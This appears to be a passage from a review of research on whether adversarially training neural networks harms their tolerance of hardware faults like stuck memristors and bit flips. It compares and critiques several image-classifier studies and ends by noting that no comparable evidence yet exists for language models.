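Duddu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they think makes the network rely on a few units. The spread of the weights on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this explanation, with a standard deviation of 0.125 in the adversarially trained network and 0.032 in the regularized one. The comparison again doesn't include an ordinarily trained network.

Overfitting is common in adversarial training. In one example from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a ResNet-18 classified 84% of altered training images correctly after 200 epochs, but only 43% of altered test images. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* followed such a network through training and found that its loss on altered images became more sensitive to weight changes as the network overfitted. Stopping training early avoided much of this.

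In the digit experiment, though, overfitting can't be the main cause of the fragility. Dangarikar and Merkel's adversarially trained network classified 98.35% of unaltered test images correctly, so the gap between its training and test accuracy was at most 1.65 points. It also classified more than 91% of altered test images correctly. The remaining possible causes are the shifted boundary, a few large weights or the extra epochs. Nobody has yet separated these by measuring margins and weight sizes in the same networks.

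### Does training on faults help against adversarial inputs?

Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, report that training networks to tolerate hardware faults also makes them more robust to adversarial attacks. They simulated memristor networks with 32 hidden units on Fashion-MNIST and repeated the tests on MNIST. At each training step, they treated a new random 20% of the devices as stuck off. They then tested the trained networks against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss.

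Networks trained this way were more accurate than ordinary ones at every attack strength shown. When 10% of the devices were stuck during the test, training with 20% stuck worked better than training with the same 10%.

These faults were more severe than weights stuck at zero. In the paper's example of weight storage, each weight uses a pair of devices, and a weight of zero sets both to the middle of their range. If one device sticks off, the weight jumps to half the largest value. If 20% of the devices are stuck independently, 36% of the weights have at least one bad device.

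But all the comparisons between the two kinds of training used networks with stuck devices. The fault-trained networks were already more accurate before any attack, which may explain much of their lead under attack. Showing that training on faults protects against altered inputs would also require comparing the networks on hardware without faults.

The attack was weak too, because it took a single step and the attacker computed it for a fault-free copy of the network. Joksas and colleagues justify this on the grounds that each chip has its own stuck devices, which an outsider wouldn't normally know. They also suspect that the attacker not knowing which devices are stuck explains why stuck devices mattered less as the attack grew stronger. An attacker who could query the actual chip would have better information. The researchers' preferred explanation for the benefit, which they offer as speculation,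 is that random faults act as noise in training and so as regularization.

#### An asymmetric result

Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues say that better fault tolerance generally brings better resistance to attacks, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. The evidence comes from a ResNet-18 trained first to resist small pixel changes and then with random bit flips in its weights. The second round of training improved its accuracy under both attacks and faults.

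This doesn't show what fault training does by itself. The network had already learned to resist attacks, and before injecting any faults, the researchers froze the layers that mattered most for that resistance because they expected fault training to damage it. The improvement under attack could also come from the additional training. The researchers are more cautious in their introduction than in their summary, and concede there that fault-aware training "does not always preserve adversarial robustness".

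#### Worst-case changes to the weights

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tested the idea on much stronger attacks. Its method combines adversarial training with harmful changes V to the weights:

minimise over W: max over V of E_data [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(x + δ; W + V), t ) ]

In each layer, the size of the weight change V is at most a small fraction γ of the size of the weights. At each step, the program alters the images, finds a weight change that raises the loss for the whole batch, computes the update with the changed weights, and removes the weight change. This adds about 8% to the training time.

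On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 55.39% accuracy on altered images at its best point in training, compared with 52.79% for plain adversarial training. By the end of training the gap had widened to 54.73% against 44.44%, because the plain version had overfitted. A larger network gained 1.4 points under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, and lost half a point on unaltered images.

Random weight changes left accuracy on altered images almost unchanged up to γ = 0.3 and reduced it from γ = 0.6. Hardware faults are usually random too. If a share p of a layer's weights sticks at zero, the squared size of the change is about p times the squared size of the weights, so γ is about √p. A γ of 0.3 corresponds to 9% of the weights stuck at zero. The harmful changes that did help had a γ of around 0.005, equivalent to losing one typical weight in 40,000.

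That test randomly shifted all the weights by small amounts rather than setting a few to zero, so the comparison is only about size. Still, the result makes Joksas and colleagues' explanation less convincing, because if random noise in the weights were enough to protect a network from altered inputs, it should have shown some benefit here.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, dispute that training with weight changes helps because it makes the network robust to them. They repeated the training with changes ranging from one-eighth to eight times the usual size. Small changes improved accuracy on altered images a little, and large ones reduced it significantly. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are "not mutually beneficial". In their view, the network has limited capacity, and resisting large weight changes uses capacity it needs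 to resist altered inputs. They attribute the benefit of small changes mainly to less overfitting.

Yu and colleagues support this with a modified method that changes the weights only for altered images the network already handles well, since it is likely to memorise those. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 58.55% accuracy on altered images, compared with 55.54% with the original method. In a larger network, the gain was 4.3 points against one standard attack but only 0.8 against another, so part of it may depend on the attack. They did not measure how well their networks withstood weight changes after training, but inferred it from the size of the weight changes during training.

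The strongest evidence that the two properties can go together comes from comparing many adversarially trained networks with each other. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* measured how much random noise in the weights, up to half the size of each layer's weights, raises the loss on altered images:

average over V of [ worst loss on altered inputs with W + V ] − [ worst loss on altered inputs with W ]

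Across many training methods on CIFAR-10, networks whose loss rose less when their weights were changed also had a lower loss on altered test images. Methods designed only to resist attacks made networks less sensitive to weight changes, and methods designed only to reduce that sensitivity, including weight clipping, improved resistance to attacks. The relationship was stronger for random weight changes than for those chosen to do harm.

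This doesn't contradict the finding that adversarial training harms fault tolerance. All these networks had adversarial training, so the comparison only ranks them against each other and doesn't show whether they tolerate faults as well as ordinary networks do. The measure also uses altered images, whereas most fault studies measure sensitivity to weight changes on unaltered images. According to the paper, that sensitivity need not be related to adversarial robustness.

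### Training for both, and the cost in accuracy

Fault training on its own can work with little loss of ordinary accuracy. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports that its CIFAR-10 networks with 8-bit weights gained a useful tolerance of random bit errors and lost less than 0.8 points. Most of the loss in a combined scheme comes from adversarial training, which lowered the accuracy of Fasfous and colleagues' networks by about ten points before they did anything about faults.

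With strong weight decay added, the smaller network lost another 3.9 points, while the larger one gained 0.7. Fasfous and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, since strong decay pushes many weights towards zero and a small network can't do without them. Even the larger network remained less fault tolerant than its ordinary version, with an overall failure rate of 36% compared with 22%. Weight decay is therefore only a partial remedy, and it doesn't help with faults in the weights.

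Tsai and colleagues added a penalty based on their formula for how far weight changes can shrink the margin. They scored networks on accuracy over a range of attacks on the inputs and weights together, and combining the penalty with adversarial training raised this score by about 24%. A version with penalties for both kinds of change but no adversarial examples scored lower, so the penalties apparently could not replace training on altered images.

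Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues' scheme has the most stages. After training the network against pixel changes and with bit flips, it converts the network to low-bit integers and stores the top bits of each weight three times for a majority vote. The table shows each network's original accuracy on unaltered images without faults, and how many percentage points lower its accuracy was after each stage.

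| Network and data | Original accuracy | Loss after training against pixel changes | Loss after training with bit flips | Loss in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.82% | 0.69 | 1.48 | 1.13 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.44% | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, traffic signs | 99.89% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 85.30% | 3.91 | 7.10 | 12.18 |

The loss in ordinary accuracy ranges from about half a percentage point to 12 points. These figures are uncertain because another table in the paper swaps the two accuracies for ResNet-18, giving 91.69% for the unprotected network and 92.82% for the final version. If that table is correct, protection improved ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy.

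With 1% of its weight bits flipped, the final ResNet-18 kept 74.71% accuracy, while the unprotected one fell to 9.99%. Most of this gain probably comes from the last stage, which added triple storage and changed the number format. The paper's description of its graph says that before this stage, the network still tolerated faults less well than the original. The protected VGG-11 reached only 13.95% at the highest fault rate tested, hardly better than guessing.

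Resistance to attacks improved in most cases. The ResNet-18's accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, rose from 12.68% to 31.01%. The Swin-Tiny's fell slightly, from 28.03% to 27.52%, although the text lists this attack among those where the network improved most. The attacks on the Swin-Tiny changed each pixel by only 0.0005, which is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file if pixels run from 0 to 1.

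### From small image classifiers to a general claim

Only Duddu and colleagues, Dangarikar and Merkel, and Joksas and colleagues used faults that hold weights or devices at a fixed value, and in all three studies that value was zero or off. None tested an adversarially trained network with high bits stuck at 1 or memristors stuck on, faults that can do much more damage.

Results for bit flips partly apply to stuck bits, because a bit stuck at the wrong value causes the same error in a weight as a flip. Fasfous and colleagues' results for weight flips are therefore reasonable evidence about stuck bits in digital memory, though their flips came and went during the calculation. Their results for activations apply to a faulty arithmetic unit or a faulty memory for intermediate results. The 25% gain from weight decay is one of the activation results, so it doesn't show a gain in tolerance to stuck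 weights.

Several teams, testing different faults and different defenses against attacks, found that networks that resisted attacks better tolerated faults less well. Each study has a serious weakness, but together they support the claim that adversarial training can harm fault tolerance in small image classifiers, so an engineer who needs both properties should measure both. They don't show that the harm always occurs. The two properties are independent in principle, and the gentler settings in Duddu and colleagues' tests and the better-regularized networks in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* suggest that the size of the harm depends on how the training is done.

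None of these experiments involved a language model. The closest evidence comes from Rubey and colleagues, who tested agents with faulty weights against hidden instructions but didn't compare models with and without adversarial training. Language models also differ from image classifiers in ways that could matter here, since a single weight can be indispensable and an attacker changes words instead of shifting pixels slightly. It isn't known whether training a language model to resist hostile prompts makes it more or less tolerant of stuck weights.
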